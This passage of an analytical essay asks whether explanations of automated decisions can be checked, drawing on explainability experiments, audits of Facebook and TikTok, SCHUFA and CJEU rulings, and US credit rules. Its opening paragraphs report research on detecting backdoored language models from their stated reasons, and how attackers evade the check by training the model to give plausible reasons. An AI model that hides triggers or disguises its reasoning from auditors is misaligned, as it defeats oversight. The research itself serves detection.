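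On every task except news, fewer than 2 per cent of texts with a trigger both got the attacker's label and passed the check. The check wrongly flagged at most 3.7 per cent of clean texts on any task. It did better than every other detector in the comparison, including one that tests whether the model's reasoning supports its answer. Apparently, a mismatch between the reason and the text was a more useful clue than a mismatch between the reason and the label.

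The check worked less well on news topics with Qwen. About half of the texts with one type of trigger got past it, compared with 1 per cent on Mistral. Liu and Zou attribute this to differences in how the two models write reasons.

The check failed when the attacker also trained the model to write reasons that fitted the text. Liu and Zou tested this with Qwen on news topics. Even with a threshold that flagged 10 per cent of clean texts, the check missed between 69 and 92 per cent of texts with a trigger, depending on the type of backdoor. For some types, it was worse than chance at ranking texts by how suspicious they were.

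They then tried a more demanding procedure for texts that pass the first check. The model has to quote its evidence, and the auditor tests whether the model gives the same label to the quotations alone, to the text without them and to separate parts of the text. This reduced the share that got through to between 46 and 63 per cent at the same rate of false alarms. The procedure may help decide which cases a person should review, but that share is far too high for automatic protection. The procedure also relies on the tampered model to check its own evidence, and an exact quotation may contain the trigger.

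Liu and Zou therefore call explanations "useful traces, not certificates". An auditor might want to establish that a reason is grounded in the text, that the quoted text supports the label, and that it caused the decision. Their checks gave strong evidence about grounding when nobody had disguised the reasons, and partial evidence about support. Establishing the cause remains an open problem. A provider that wants to hide its reasons for refusing people resembles the attacker in the harder test, because it controls both the model's decisions and the explanations.

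## Experiments on people: whether recipients notice a wrong explanation

A provider gains little from a convenient explanation if recipients can tell it is wrong. Most experiments on people have tested whether an explanation helps them notice a wrong prediction, and only a few have deliberately given them a bad explanation.

### Misleading and meaningless explanations

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tried to mislead law students about a model for bail decisions. They asked 47 students which of 37 facts about a defendant such a model should and should not use. The students objected most to race and gender, and the facts they most wanted it to use were earlier jail terms and missed court dates. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model from if-then rules that used race and gender and ignored the other two facts. They also computed three simpler sets of rules that imitated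 the model, each reproducing 97 to 99 per cent of its outputs.

Next, 41 of the students saw either the real rules or one of the imitations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Of those who saw the real rules, 9 per cent would. The figure was 70 per cent for an imitation that left out race and gender, and 88 per cent for one that also included jail terms and missed court dates. Only 10 per cent of those who saw an imitation with all four facts would deploy the model. Each group had only about ten people, so the percentages are rough, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

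The misleading rules contained no clue that would have shown the students what was missing. They matched the model's behaviour closely because other facts in a defendant's file can stand in for race. These were global explanations, but a letter about a single refusal can leave out an objectionable reason in the same way. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other students explore different descriptions of the model, including ones organised by race or gender, and only one trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish much, but the result supports Huang and Grote's proposal to let people ask their own questions.

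Professionals who see many explanations might be harder to mislead. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with three analysts who review payments to an online retailer when its fraud model is uncertain. Half the payments were fraudulent. The analysts judged 62 per cent correctly from the payment details alone, but only 51 per cent, about the same as guessing, when they also saw the model's risk score. Adding an explanation that listed the six most important inputs raised accuracy to between 57 and 60 per cent, depending on the explanation method. This gain over the score alone was small enough to be due to chance.

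In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts in a more realistic setting. About 15 per cent of the payments were fraudulent, as in the analysts' normal work, and the analysts could pass doubtful ones to a senior colleague. The main measure was the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions, which counts a missed fraud as more costly than a blocked customer. Each experimental condition had 500 payments.

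This time the risk score helped, raising accuracy from 77 to 82 per cent and cutting the average decision from 79 seconds to 51. Explanations added 6 to 16 seconds without any measurable improvement. The analysts lost 8.9 per cent of revenue with the score alone and 9.7 to 11.6 per cent with explanations, a difference that could be due to chance. They nevertheless felt sure of more of their decisions with explanations, 27 to 36 per cent compared with 24 per cent with the score alone.

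Amarasinghe and colleagues also showed the analysts fake explanations. Some listed inputs picked at random, and others listed irrelevant details such as the seconds in a payment's timestamp. The analysts rated this information as much poorer and were less confident than with real explanations, which shows they noticed that something was wrong. But their decisions were about as good as before. They lost 9.0 per cent of revenue with random explanations and 9.7 per cent with irrelevant ones, and did not refer more payments to a senior colleague.

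Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the analysts had learned to ignore explanations, since the fake ones came last, after 1,500 payments with real ones. If so, the experiment shows that professionals can recognise a nonsensical explanation, but not that they would notice a wrong one that looked plausible. A list of sensible inputs taken from the wrong model would have been much harder to spot than an explanation that cited the seconds in a timestamp.

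### True explanations and missed mistakes

A true explanation might at least help people notice when a model is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,800 people recruited online, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum, like the bank's, and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the predicted price. Since the weights of such a model are also its gradient, the participants who saw them had a faithful explanation of every prediction.

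People who used a version of the model with two inputs and visible weights were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used a version with eight inputs and hidden weights, even though on ordinary apartments they would have done better, on average, by copying the model.

The model greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the reason could be seen in its weights. Yet in the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the weights corrected this price less than people who did not. The reported test statistics imply a gap of about a fifth of a standard deviation. When 750 new participants did the same task with prices scaled down to typical US levels, the gap was about a third of a standard deviation.

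In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they learned anything about the model, and the gap disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that in the earlier experiments the extra numbers had distracted people from the odd apartment. In the fourth experiment, they therefore warned some participants that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, but the warning didn't explain how the model worked. Among participants who got no warning, those who saw the weights again did worse, by about a third of a standard deviation. The warning improved estimates, and seeing the weights then no longer made a significant difference.

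People also struggle to use a true account of a model when the model is complicated. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 participants to work out a model's output, and then how it would change if the input changed slightly. An applicant faces the second task when she wants to know whether paying off £2,000 would help. Researchers usually consider the types of model tested easy to interpret, but participants' accuracy fell as the number of steps in the calculation rose.

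### Answers that people can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a theory of why explanations so often fail to improve decisions. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer with less effort than solving the problem herself. Suppose an AI is asked whether there is a way through a maze, and it answers yes and draws a path. Finding a path may take a long search, but following one takes seconds. If the path runs through a wall, the person knows not to rely on the answer, but she still has to search for herself because a different path might work.

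Explanations of this kind can make even a poor AI useful. In an example from the paper, an AI sorts images into a thousand classes and is right only 10 per cent of the time, while a person working alone is right 80 per cent of the time. If the explanations always let her recognise when the AI is correct, she can accept those answers and solve the rest herself. She will then be right in 10 per cent of cases plus 80 per cent of the other 90, which is 82 per cent. Fok and Weld call this complementary performance, meaning that a person and an AI together do better than either alone.

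The same form of explanation can pass this test on one task and fail it on another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to confirm where Einstein was born, but a highlighted sentence of praise is not enough to confirm that a film review is favourable, because the reviewer may go on to condemn the film. Explanations of loan decisions usually fail the test too. A loan officer who learns that debt counted heavily against an applicant still cannot tell whether the applicant would have repaid, because nobody can know that in advance.

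Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier experiments, including those of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and Jesus and their colleagues. They judged that the explanations allowed verification in only five, which involved mazes, quiz questions and other questions with definite answers. In all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. The same was true of only three of the other 24 results, and in those three it was also true when people saw only the AI's answers and its confidence in them.

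The split is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. Mazes and quizzes also differ from loans and parole in many ways besides whether the explanations allow verification. A stronger test would vary the explanation and keep the task the same. The paper sketches one in which the AI has to say which of a maze's three exits is nearest. Fok and Weld predict that drawing the shortest path to each exit will help people, but that drawing only the shortest path to the chosen exit will not, because people cannot compare it with the alternatives.

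Two recent studies fit the theory but don't test it severely. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) compared different explanations of a predictive policing system. Participants who saw a hybrid of text and visuals gave the system an average trust score of 61, against 41 for the others. However, the type of explanation made no major difference to whether participants trusted the system appropriately, relying on it when they should and not when they shouldn't.

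The other study, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), measured how often 48 participants agreed with an AI's parole recommendations, whether or not these were correct. They agreed 58.9 per cent of the time without explanations of the AI's fairness and 56.6 per cent of the time with them. The difference is not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of nearly 7 percentage points to a rise of 2. Participants' confidence in their decisions hardly changed. The overall rate of agreement does not show whether the recommendations people rejected were the incorrect ones.

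Neither study gave people an easy way to check the answer, so Fok and Weld would have expected little improvement in either. The warning about unusual apartments is more informative because it helped people correct errors by pointing them to something they could judge for themselves.

Fok and Weld also argue that, for a single decision, it hardly matters whether an explanation is faithful, and that an invented justification is good enough if it lets the person confirm the answer. That is reasonable for a loan officer who wants to make the right decision, but a regulator who wants to know why the bank refused somebody has to verify the explanation itself.

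### People who receive one decision

All 29 results in Fok and Weld's collection concern people who make decisions with an AI's advice, and such people can often learn from many cases. The fraud analysts reviewed 3,500 payments in the second experiment alone, and participants in the first apartment experiment practised on ten apartments and saw what each had sold for. With enough experience, a professional can estimate how often the AI is right, learn which cases it handles badly, and stop reading explanations that don't help, but an applicant with only one letter cannot learn in this way.

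Experiments that put people in the affected person's position mostly measure their attitudes. ResponseSource's November 2026 press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* described a study by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group received an explanation of how the AI worked, another received an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received none.

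On a seven-point scale, people's confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 if they learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 if they learned how it had reached its recommendation. The researchers found that explanations increased trust by making the process seem fairer, mainly because people felt that the court respected them. This feeling accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the relationship between explanations and trust.

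The press release describes no comparison between correct and incorrect rulings, or between true and false explanations. If the effect is the same in every case, explanations discourage justified appeals as well as unjustified ones. Suppose 1,000 people lose their cases, 100 of them wrongly, and explanations reduce the share who appeal from 60 to 45 per cent. The court hears 150 fewer appeals, 15 of which would have come from people who should have won. An explanation that helped people judge whether their ruling was correct would reduce appeals among the 900 who rightly lost and increase them among the other 100.

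Fewer hopeless appeals would save money and shorten disputes. But fewer appeals would also benefit a court or bank that wants to avoid scrutiny, even if its explanations were false. If nobody appeals a mistake, the people who could correct it never learn of it. However, the participants' average intention to appeal stayed above the midpoint of the scale, and people who imagine losing a case may behave differently from people who have lost one.

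The Dublin result complicates a common argument for explanations. In the University of Amsterdam's *AI in court* (2026), the legal scholar Ljubiša Metikoš argues that judicial AI must be explainable so that citizens can contest decisions. But explanations may make people less inclined to bring a challenge even as they make one possible. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) examine utilitarian and rights-based reasons for giving litigants an explanation, and the Dublin result bears on them differently. A general fall in appeals is harmful if explanations are meant to help correct errors, unless the abandoned appeals were mostly hopeless. If the purpose is to treat litigants with respect, the fact that they feel respected counts in favour of explanations, but a court that gave them a false explanation would not be respecting them.

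Affected people also judge a system by what they get from it. The psychologist Pfeuffer reports an experiment in which 929 participants considered AI systems that allocated resources in four scenarios. The outcome was favourable or unfavourable, and transparency was low, balanced or high. A favourable outcome was the strongest predictor of whether participants trusted the system and thought it fair. Providers and auditors therefore cannot treat recipients' satisfaction or complaints as evidence of whether a system's explanations are true.

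Both of these experiments used imagined decisions and measured trust, perceived fairness and intentions, not whether participants could tell a true explanation from a false one. Evidence from real cases is even scarcer. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of AI evaluations, found no study of how AI-assisted processes in the UK justice system affected the people whose cases went through them. To find out whether explanations protect such people, researchers would have to give them true and false explanations of right and wrong decisions, and compare who appeals. Even true explanations might not lead people who received wrong decisions to appeal, because an accurate account of a model seldom shows that it was wrong about the person reading it.

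## What deployed explanations and court cases show

Facebook, TikTok and credit agencies give people local explanations every day, but outsiders have rarely been able to check them against the facts. Researchers did this for Facebook and TikTok by arranging to know the facts in advance. That is seldom possible in credit scoring, where people have gone to court instead.

### Reasons checked against known facts

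Since 2014, Facebook has offered users an explanation under the heading "Why am I seeing this ad?" According to *Why am I Still Seeing This* (2024), the explanation lists criteria that the advertiser chose, such as interests and location. Since 2023 it has also listed the user's activities that influenced the choice of ad. Machine-learning models similar to the ones that deliver the ads select these activities. Users cannot check the listed criteria, because only the advertiser and Facebook know which ones the advertiser actually chose.

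Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues got round this in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018) by buying ads themselves. Volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded the ads they saw on Facebook and the accompanying explanations. The researchers then targeted their own ads at the volunteers. Because they had set the targeting criteria, they could compare those criteria with the explanation each volunteer received.

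The explanations were often incomplete or misleading, as *Targeted and Troublesome* (2023) also notes in a review of earlier work. Apart from basic facts such as age and location, an explanation named at most one of the advertiser's criteria, usually the one that applied to the most people. Some also suggested criteria the advertiser had never chosen. *Facebook's Advertising Platform* (2018) criticizes Facebook for displaying only the two most innocuous criteria, usually location and age, when the advertiser might have used more personal ones.

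Advertisers could exploit this. Suppose a lender aims an ad at people who own a smartphone and have shown an interest in debt relief. If the explanation lists only the more common attribute, the user learns that the lender wanted to reach smartphone owners. That is true, but it omits the interest in debt relief, which is the criterion she would care about. The bank with two pass marks could similarly mention debt and leave out birthplace.

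The researchers who ran the campaign also could not see how Facebook chose among eligible users. If a million people meet an advertiser's criteria and the budget covers 10,000 of them, Facebook's models choose which 10,000 see the ad. A complete list of the criteria explains why a user was eligible but not why the models chose her. This choice matters more as advertisers leave more of the targeting to Facebook.

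*Why am I Still Seeing This* approached that problem through a survey of users, with ads about parenting and body weight control. People who had asked to see fewer ads on one of these topics could not learn from the explanations why they still got them. Most explanations of local ads mentioned no location criterion. This omission is weaker evidence than one from a campaign with known criteria, because the advertiser may have left the choice of location to Facebook's models. Even then, a user in the right town would not learn that her location had mattered.

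TikTok explains its video recommendations by referring to the user's behaviour, which few people could recall in enough detail to check. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou therefore used automated accounts, known as sock puppets, in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (2024). *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (2022) lists sock puppets among five standard ways to audit an algorithm, which also include reading its code and studying real users.

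A sock puppet account is controlled entirely by a program, so the researcher has a complete record of what it has done. If TikTok says it recommended a video because the user commented on similar ones, but the account has never commented on anything, the reason is false. Mousavi and colleagues found that some of TikTok's reasons did not match what their accounts had done.

A complete record of an account's activity can refute a platform's stated reason for a recommendation more easily than it can confirm it. Suppose an account has watched fifty cooking videos and TikTok recommends another because the user "watched similar videos". The record is consistent with that reason, but TikTok may have recommended the video to everyone in the country that day. To test whether the viewing history made a difference, a researcher would need to compare many pairs of accounts with identical histories except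 that only one account in each pair had watched the cooking videos, since recommendations also vary by chance.

*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits of the platform were hard to reproduce and that their findings held only for a short time. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) notes that previous studies had mainly tested TikTok's website, and presents a method for testing the mobile app, which more people use.

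Ordinary users have none of these tools. *Behind the Feed* (2026) examined 210 notices and controls that six large social media platforms use to disclose or explain their decisions. These notices and controls often made a decision easier to understand but gave users few ways to verify or contest it, especially for recommendations. The study did not assess whether the explanations were accurate, because that cannot be judged from the interface alone.

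A lender would be much harder to audit with sock puppets. An invented applicant has no credit history, and a researcher who fabricated one for a loan application could be committing fraud. The facts needed to test an explanation of a credit score therefore usually have to come from the provider. European courts have spent several years deciding what providers must disclose and to whom.

### When a score counts as a decision

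SCHUFA is Germany's best-known credit agency. It holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the consumer federation vzbv. SCHUFA calculates how likely each person is to pay by comparing her record with those of people who had similar records in the past, and sells the result to banks, phone companies and other businesses.

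Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of their data and, where there is such a decision, to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Because SCHUFA calculates the score and a bank refuses the loan, each could deny that it owed an explanation. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, compares the result to ping-pong. The bank sent people to SCHUFA, which replied that it only supplied a probability and that the bank had made the decision. Lecture slides by Blasek (2025) describe the same problem, with the refused customer getting no answer from either side.

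A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise the right to an explanation would have had no effect, because the lender had to provide one but did not know the method, and SCHUFA knew the method but had no duty to explain it.

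The ruling put the duty on the organisation that could explain the score, but a full explanation of a refusal must also cover how the bank used the score. If SCHUFA gives someone a 91 per cent chance of paying and the bank requires 93, only the bank can explain why it set that threshold. The ruling also left the woman to prove that the bank had relied heavily on the score, although she could not see how the bank made its decisions.

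### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The next case, which the CJEU decided on 27 February 2025, concerned what the explanation has to contain. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her credit as insufficient. An Austrian court found, in a final decision, that the agency had broken the GDPR by failing to give her meaningful information about the logic involved, or at least adequate reasons why it could not. When she tried to enforce that decision, a second Austrian court could not tell what the agency had to do, so it asked the CJEU.

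The CJEU answered that the agency must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. The court added that the agency might do this by telling her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The bank's letter about £3,000 of debt would meet part of this standard, but the bank would also have to tell the applicant that it used her income and years in work.

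The words "actually applied" in effect require an agency by law to explain the model it used. An agency that explained a respectable substitute instead would break the law, but the customer still could not detect the substitution.

The Court also held that merely communicating an algorithm is not a concise and intelligible explanation. This protects people from receiving pages of formulas that they cannot use. But an expert, such as a statistician acting for a consumer organisation, would want the formula to test the agency's description. The ruling does not prevent an agency from disclosing both a readable account and the formula, although few agencies would volunteer the formula.

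If the agency believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot have a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake. This procedure matters for checking explanations because someone independent sees the information that the agency wants to withhold. As the CJEU describes it, though, the authority or court examines the information to decide on access. Whether it also tests the agency's description against the model depends on what the parties ask for and on whether it has, or can hire, the expertise.

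### The German judgments of October 2026

Janal (2026), in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, argues that most German civil courts largely kept their old positions after these rulings and found new arguments for them. One of these positions was that the weights in a credit score were a trade secret, as the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, had held in 2014.

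The courts also disagreed about who had to prove that a score had been decisive. LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a regional court judgment from April, presumed that a business that pays for an agency's scores relies on them, unless the agency can show otherwise. Two months later, the higher regional court in Nuremberg (OLG Nürnberg, 2025) put the burden on the individual. It reasoned that the agency could not be expected to help with the proof, because the agency knew no more than the individual did about how its customers made decisions. That may be true, but the ruling left the burden with the party least able to obtain the evidence.

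Four private individuals went to court to find out how SCHUFA had calculated their scores from the data it held on them. In 2023 SCHUFA had sent each of them a letter with that data and a table of the scores it had passed on in the previous twelve months. According to *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026), the tables included rating levels, probabilities of payment and the types of data used, with the default risk that SCHUFA associated with each type. The higher regional court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to provide more information, and SCHUFA appealed to Germany's highest civil court.

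On 21 October 2026, the Federal Court of Justice set aside the parts of the Dresden judgments that went against SCHUFA and sent all four cases back. SCHUFA won its appeals, but the court's written reasons were less favourable to it than the outcome. Rijo (2026) summarises those reasons in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*.

If a score was decisive in whether a business would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against one another. It cannot refuse simply by calling the method a business secret. The 2023 letters would not meet this requirement.

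The claimants have to show that the score was decisive, but the court made this much easier. Nicolas (2026) reports in *SCHUFA-Urteil* that it is initially enough that SCHUFA passed a score to a business, which made an unfavourable decision soon afterwards. The court then presumes that the score was the reason. Hubrig calls this the rule of lightning and thunder. According to Rijo, the judges named six higher regional courts that had demanded too much of consumers.

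The Dresden court now has to decide for each score whether it had such an effect. It also has to decide how much detail SCHUFA must provide and who pays the claimants' legal costs. The claimants must reword two of their requests, which the Federal Court found too vague. They may get no explanation of their "base scores", which SCHUFA calculates only for the people concerned, because the judges doubted that the right to an explanation covers a number on which no business has based a decision.

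The detail that Dresden requires will determine how much anyone could check with the new information. Rijo lists six types of data: general data such as date of birth, past payment defaults, credit activity in the previous year, credit use, length of credit history and sometimes address data. Suppose the score was a constant plus a weighted sum of six numerical ratings. A claimant who received her ratings, the six weights and the constant could recalculate her score. If SCHUFA disclosed only ratings and scores, seven people with sufficiently different records could pool their letters to work out the weights and the constant. An eighth person could then use her letter to test whether the same formula applied to her.

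The real formula is probably more complicated, and SCHUFA might be allowed to describe the weights in words. A description such as "Payment defaults counted heavily" would satisfy many people's curiosity, but no set of letters could prove it false. A ruling that requires numerical weights would therefore help verification far more than one that requires a clearer description.

Hubrig mainly objects that the right to this explanation arises only after someone has suffered a loss. A person who wants to know how SCHUFA rates her before she looks for a flat has no right to learn the weighting. Hubrig thinks the court has reduced a right of self-determination to a way to limit damage afterwards.

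The restriction also limits how well a group could audit SCHUFA. People whose applications succeeded can still get their data and scores, which may be enough to contradict an explanation that someone else received. But they cannot demand explanations, so a consumer organisation would see only explanations of unfavourable decisions and could not use them to estimate how reliable SCHUFA's explanations are in general.

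### What European law requires now

Since the 2023 and 2025 rulings, the GDPR has offered the strongest general right to a local explanation in the EU. The person affected can request the explanation under Article 15. If Article 22 permits the automated decision because a contract requires it or because she consented, she can also demand human intervention, present her case and contest the result.

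She cannot inspect the model, but a data protection authority can. Article 58 lets the authority carry out audits, enter premises to examine equipment, and order a provider to hand over any information it needs. For breaches of people's rights, it can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. With these powers, the authority could rerun an explanation method on the original model, if the model still exists. Blasek notes that outside experts and the supervisory authority already see SCHUFA's method. Their access is a check on the method in general, but it does not establish that a particular letter describes the method correctly.

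Since 20 November 2026, EU countries have had to apply the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which sets additional rules for consumer credit. If a lender's assessment involves automated processing, the consumer can ask for human intervention. This includes a clear explanation of the assessment and of the logic and risks of the processing, a chance to give her own view, and a review of the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses an application must tell the consumer if it used automated processing and how she can contest the result.

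These rights cover some cases that Article 22 does not, because they apply even when a machine did not make the decision alone. A bank that has an employee approve each computer-generated refusal still owes the applicant an explanation. The person who reviews the decision can look at the file and perhaps run the model again, and so has more access than the applicant. But the reviewer works for the lender, and may know as little as the applicant about how an outside agency calculated the applicant's score.

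Germany added a new scoring rule to its data protection law on the same date. When the rule was still a draft, the digital industry association Bitkom (2026) objected to its blanket ban on using address data and argued that the rule would not bring the promised legal certainty. An auditor can check compliance with such a ban by looking for addresses in the list of inputs, without needing an explanation of any refusal, although a model may still pick up the same information from other inputs.

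Article 86 of the EU's AI Act provides another right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on high-risk AI systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. People can ask the organisation to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them that they believe harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so the GDPR and the credit rules will apply instead to many loan refusals.

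Article 86 of the Act was originally due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed the duties for high-risk systems such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027, as the *National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so a refused applicant could argue that she already has the right. A lender could reply that a right tied to high-risk systems makes little sense before the rules for those systems apply.

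The delay affects verification whichever of them is correct. The postponed duties include keeping technical documentation, which authorities can inspect, and automatic records of a system's operation. An authority would need such records to check whether an explanation describes the version of the model that made a decision. Until December 2027, the AI Act does not require a lender to keep them.

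### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Act's Regulation B generally requires a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. A lender that refuses credit must state the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not specific enough.

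The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the regulation, publishes an official interpretation of it. Under this interpretation, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the Bureau advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. A lender can therefore write "length of residence" without saying whether the period was too short. The applicant would not learn what change would have led to approval, the kind of information the CJEU suggested.

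The interpretation also describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. The lender can choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for applicants who just passed. Other methods are acceptable if they produce substantially similar results.

The choice of comparison group can change the reasons an applicant is given. Compared with the average applicant at the fictional bank, the woman with debts of £12,000 loses the most points on debt, so debt is listed first. Suppose applicants who just pass have, on average, an income of £34,000, debts of £13,000 and six years in work, which gives them exactly 50 points. Compared with them, she loses four points on income and four on years in work, but gains two on debt. A notice based on this second comparison would list income and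 years in work and leave out debt.

Both notices would be genuine. Bordt and colleagues showed that choices such as the comparison group give a provider control over its explanations, and here the official interpretation expressly allows two groups. To find out whether a lender chose the more convenient group, an examiner would have to ask whether it used the same method for everybody and had fixed that method in advance.

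The Bureau addressed complex models in two circulars. The 2022 circular states that a lender cannot excuse itself by claiming that its technology is too complicated to explain. A footnote adds that methods which explain a model after the fact only approximate it, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may not be possible for some models. The 2023 circular warns lenders not to pick reasons from the Bureau's sample form unless they are the real ones. In May 2025 the Bureau, under new leadership, withdrew dozens of its guidance documents, but the duty to give accurate reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, not from guidance.

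The applicant can't validate the stated reasons herself, but federal examiners can inspect the records and systems of lenders they supervise, and an applicant who sues can ask the court to order disclosure. The lender must keep the application, the information it used to evaluate it and the statement of reasons for 25 months after notifying a consumer, so an examiner can compare these documents. To recalculate the reasons, the examiner would also need the model and the comparison data from the time of the decision, which the retention rule does not clearly require a lender to keep.

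### Whether courts supply the missing check

Several critics argued in 2026 that providers can meet duties like these without becoming easier to hold to account. Their main example is SCHUFA's new score. That spring, the agency began replacing a method that almost nobody outside could follow with a score based on twelve disclosed criteria. Hubrig regards the new score's transparency as largely public relations. In a Bundestag paper (2026), members of the German parliament who questioned the government about the score wrote that people still depended on assessments that were hard to follow. The consumer federation's report collects complaints about the same thing.

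Part of this criticism would apply even if SCHUFA's explanations were true. If a score really is the sum of points for twelve criteria, and a person can see her points for each, she can check the addition and look for errors in her data. That is a considerable improvement on the 2023 letters. But she still cannot judge whether a criterion deserves the points it gets, or find out what score a particular bank requires.

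The Austrian case is stronger evidence that a provider can appear to comply without giving a useful explanation. The customer won a final judgment but still did not get her explanation, because nobody could establish what the judgment required. She had to start a second set of proceedings, which reached the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, over a contract that would have cost her €120 a year. Few people would do this, so a provider can send a vague explanation at little risk.

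One argument for relying on courts is that, unlike applicants, they can see protected information, hear experts and impose consequences. This makes them the kind of forum that Bovens's definition of accountability requires. The October judgments also removed two of the obstacles that had kept claimants from getting a court to use these powers. Claimants no longer need evidence from inside the bank, and SCHUFA can no longer end the argument by invoking trade secrets.

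A few lawsuits can be enough to expose a false explanation. Suppose one in 10,000 people who receive one goes to court, and the court discovers that it is false half the time. If a provider sends the same false explanation to 100,000 people, there is over a 99 per cent chance that at least one court will expose it. If it sends only 1,000 such letters, the chance is about 5 per cent. On these invented figures, litigation is likely to expose a false explanation that an agency gives to everyone, but unlikely to expose one that a lender uses only in a few awkward cases.

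This analysis depends on the assumption that courts detect half of the false explanations brought before them. In the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet cases, the judges considered whether the agency owed an explanation and what it had to contain, but did not rule on whether a completed explanation matched the model. To decide that, a court would need to know that it had the right model. A provider willing to send a false explanation might also give the court's expert a model that is easier to defend than the one it used.

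Explanations become harder to check as time passes, even when the provider is honest. SCHUFA wrote the disputed letters in 2023, and by the time the Federal Court of Justice ruled on them in October 2026, SCHUFA was already replacing the score they described. If the Dresden court appoints an expert to test a new explanation of the old scores, the expert will have to work from whatever SCHUFA has kept.

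## What global explanations would have to provide

A global explanation describes a provider's whole model once instead of explaining its decisions one at a time. It can take several forms. A stand-in model is a simple model that imitates the one making the decisions. A feature ranking lists the model's inputs by their average importance over many cases. A published model is a decision model simple enough for the provider to print, so applicants can work out their own results.

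### A description that every decision tests

In Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's framework, a stand-in is the extreme case in which the region around each person is the entire population, so λ is 1. The main term of their upper bound is then 10,000 decisions, compared with a million for explanations that covered one applicant in a hundred.

The auditor's task is even easier here, because there is only one rule to judge. The auditor applies the stand-in to a random sample of past applicants and counts how often it matches the bank's actual decision. By the same formula that gave 738 answers for a margin of 5 percentage points, the auditor needs 18,445 decisions for a margin of one point. The auditor does not need explanations of these decisions and does not have to submit invented applicants.

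An applicant can help with this check by entering her own data into the stand-in and comparing the result with the bank's letter. If the bank claimed that the stand-in always matched its model, one mismatch would disprove the claim. But a simple model can rarely copy a complicated one perfectly, so the bank would more likely state an agreement rate, and one mismatch is no evidence against a rate of 95 per cent.

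### The people a stand-in gets wrong

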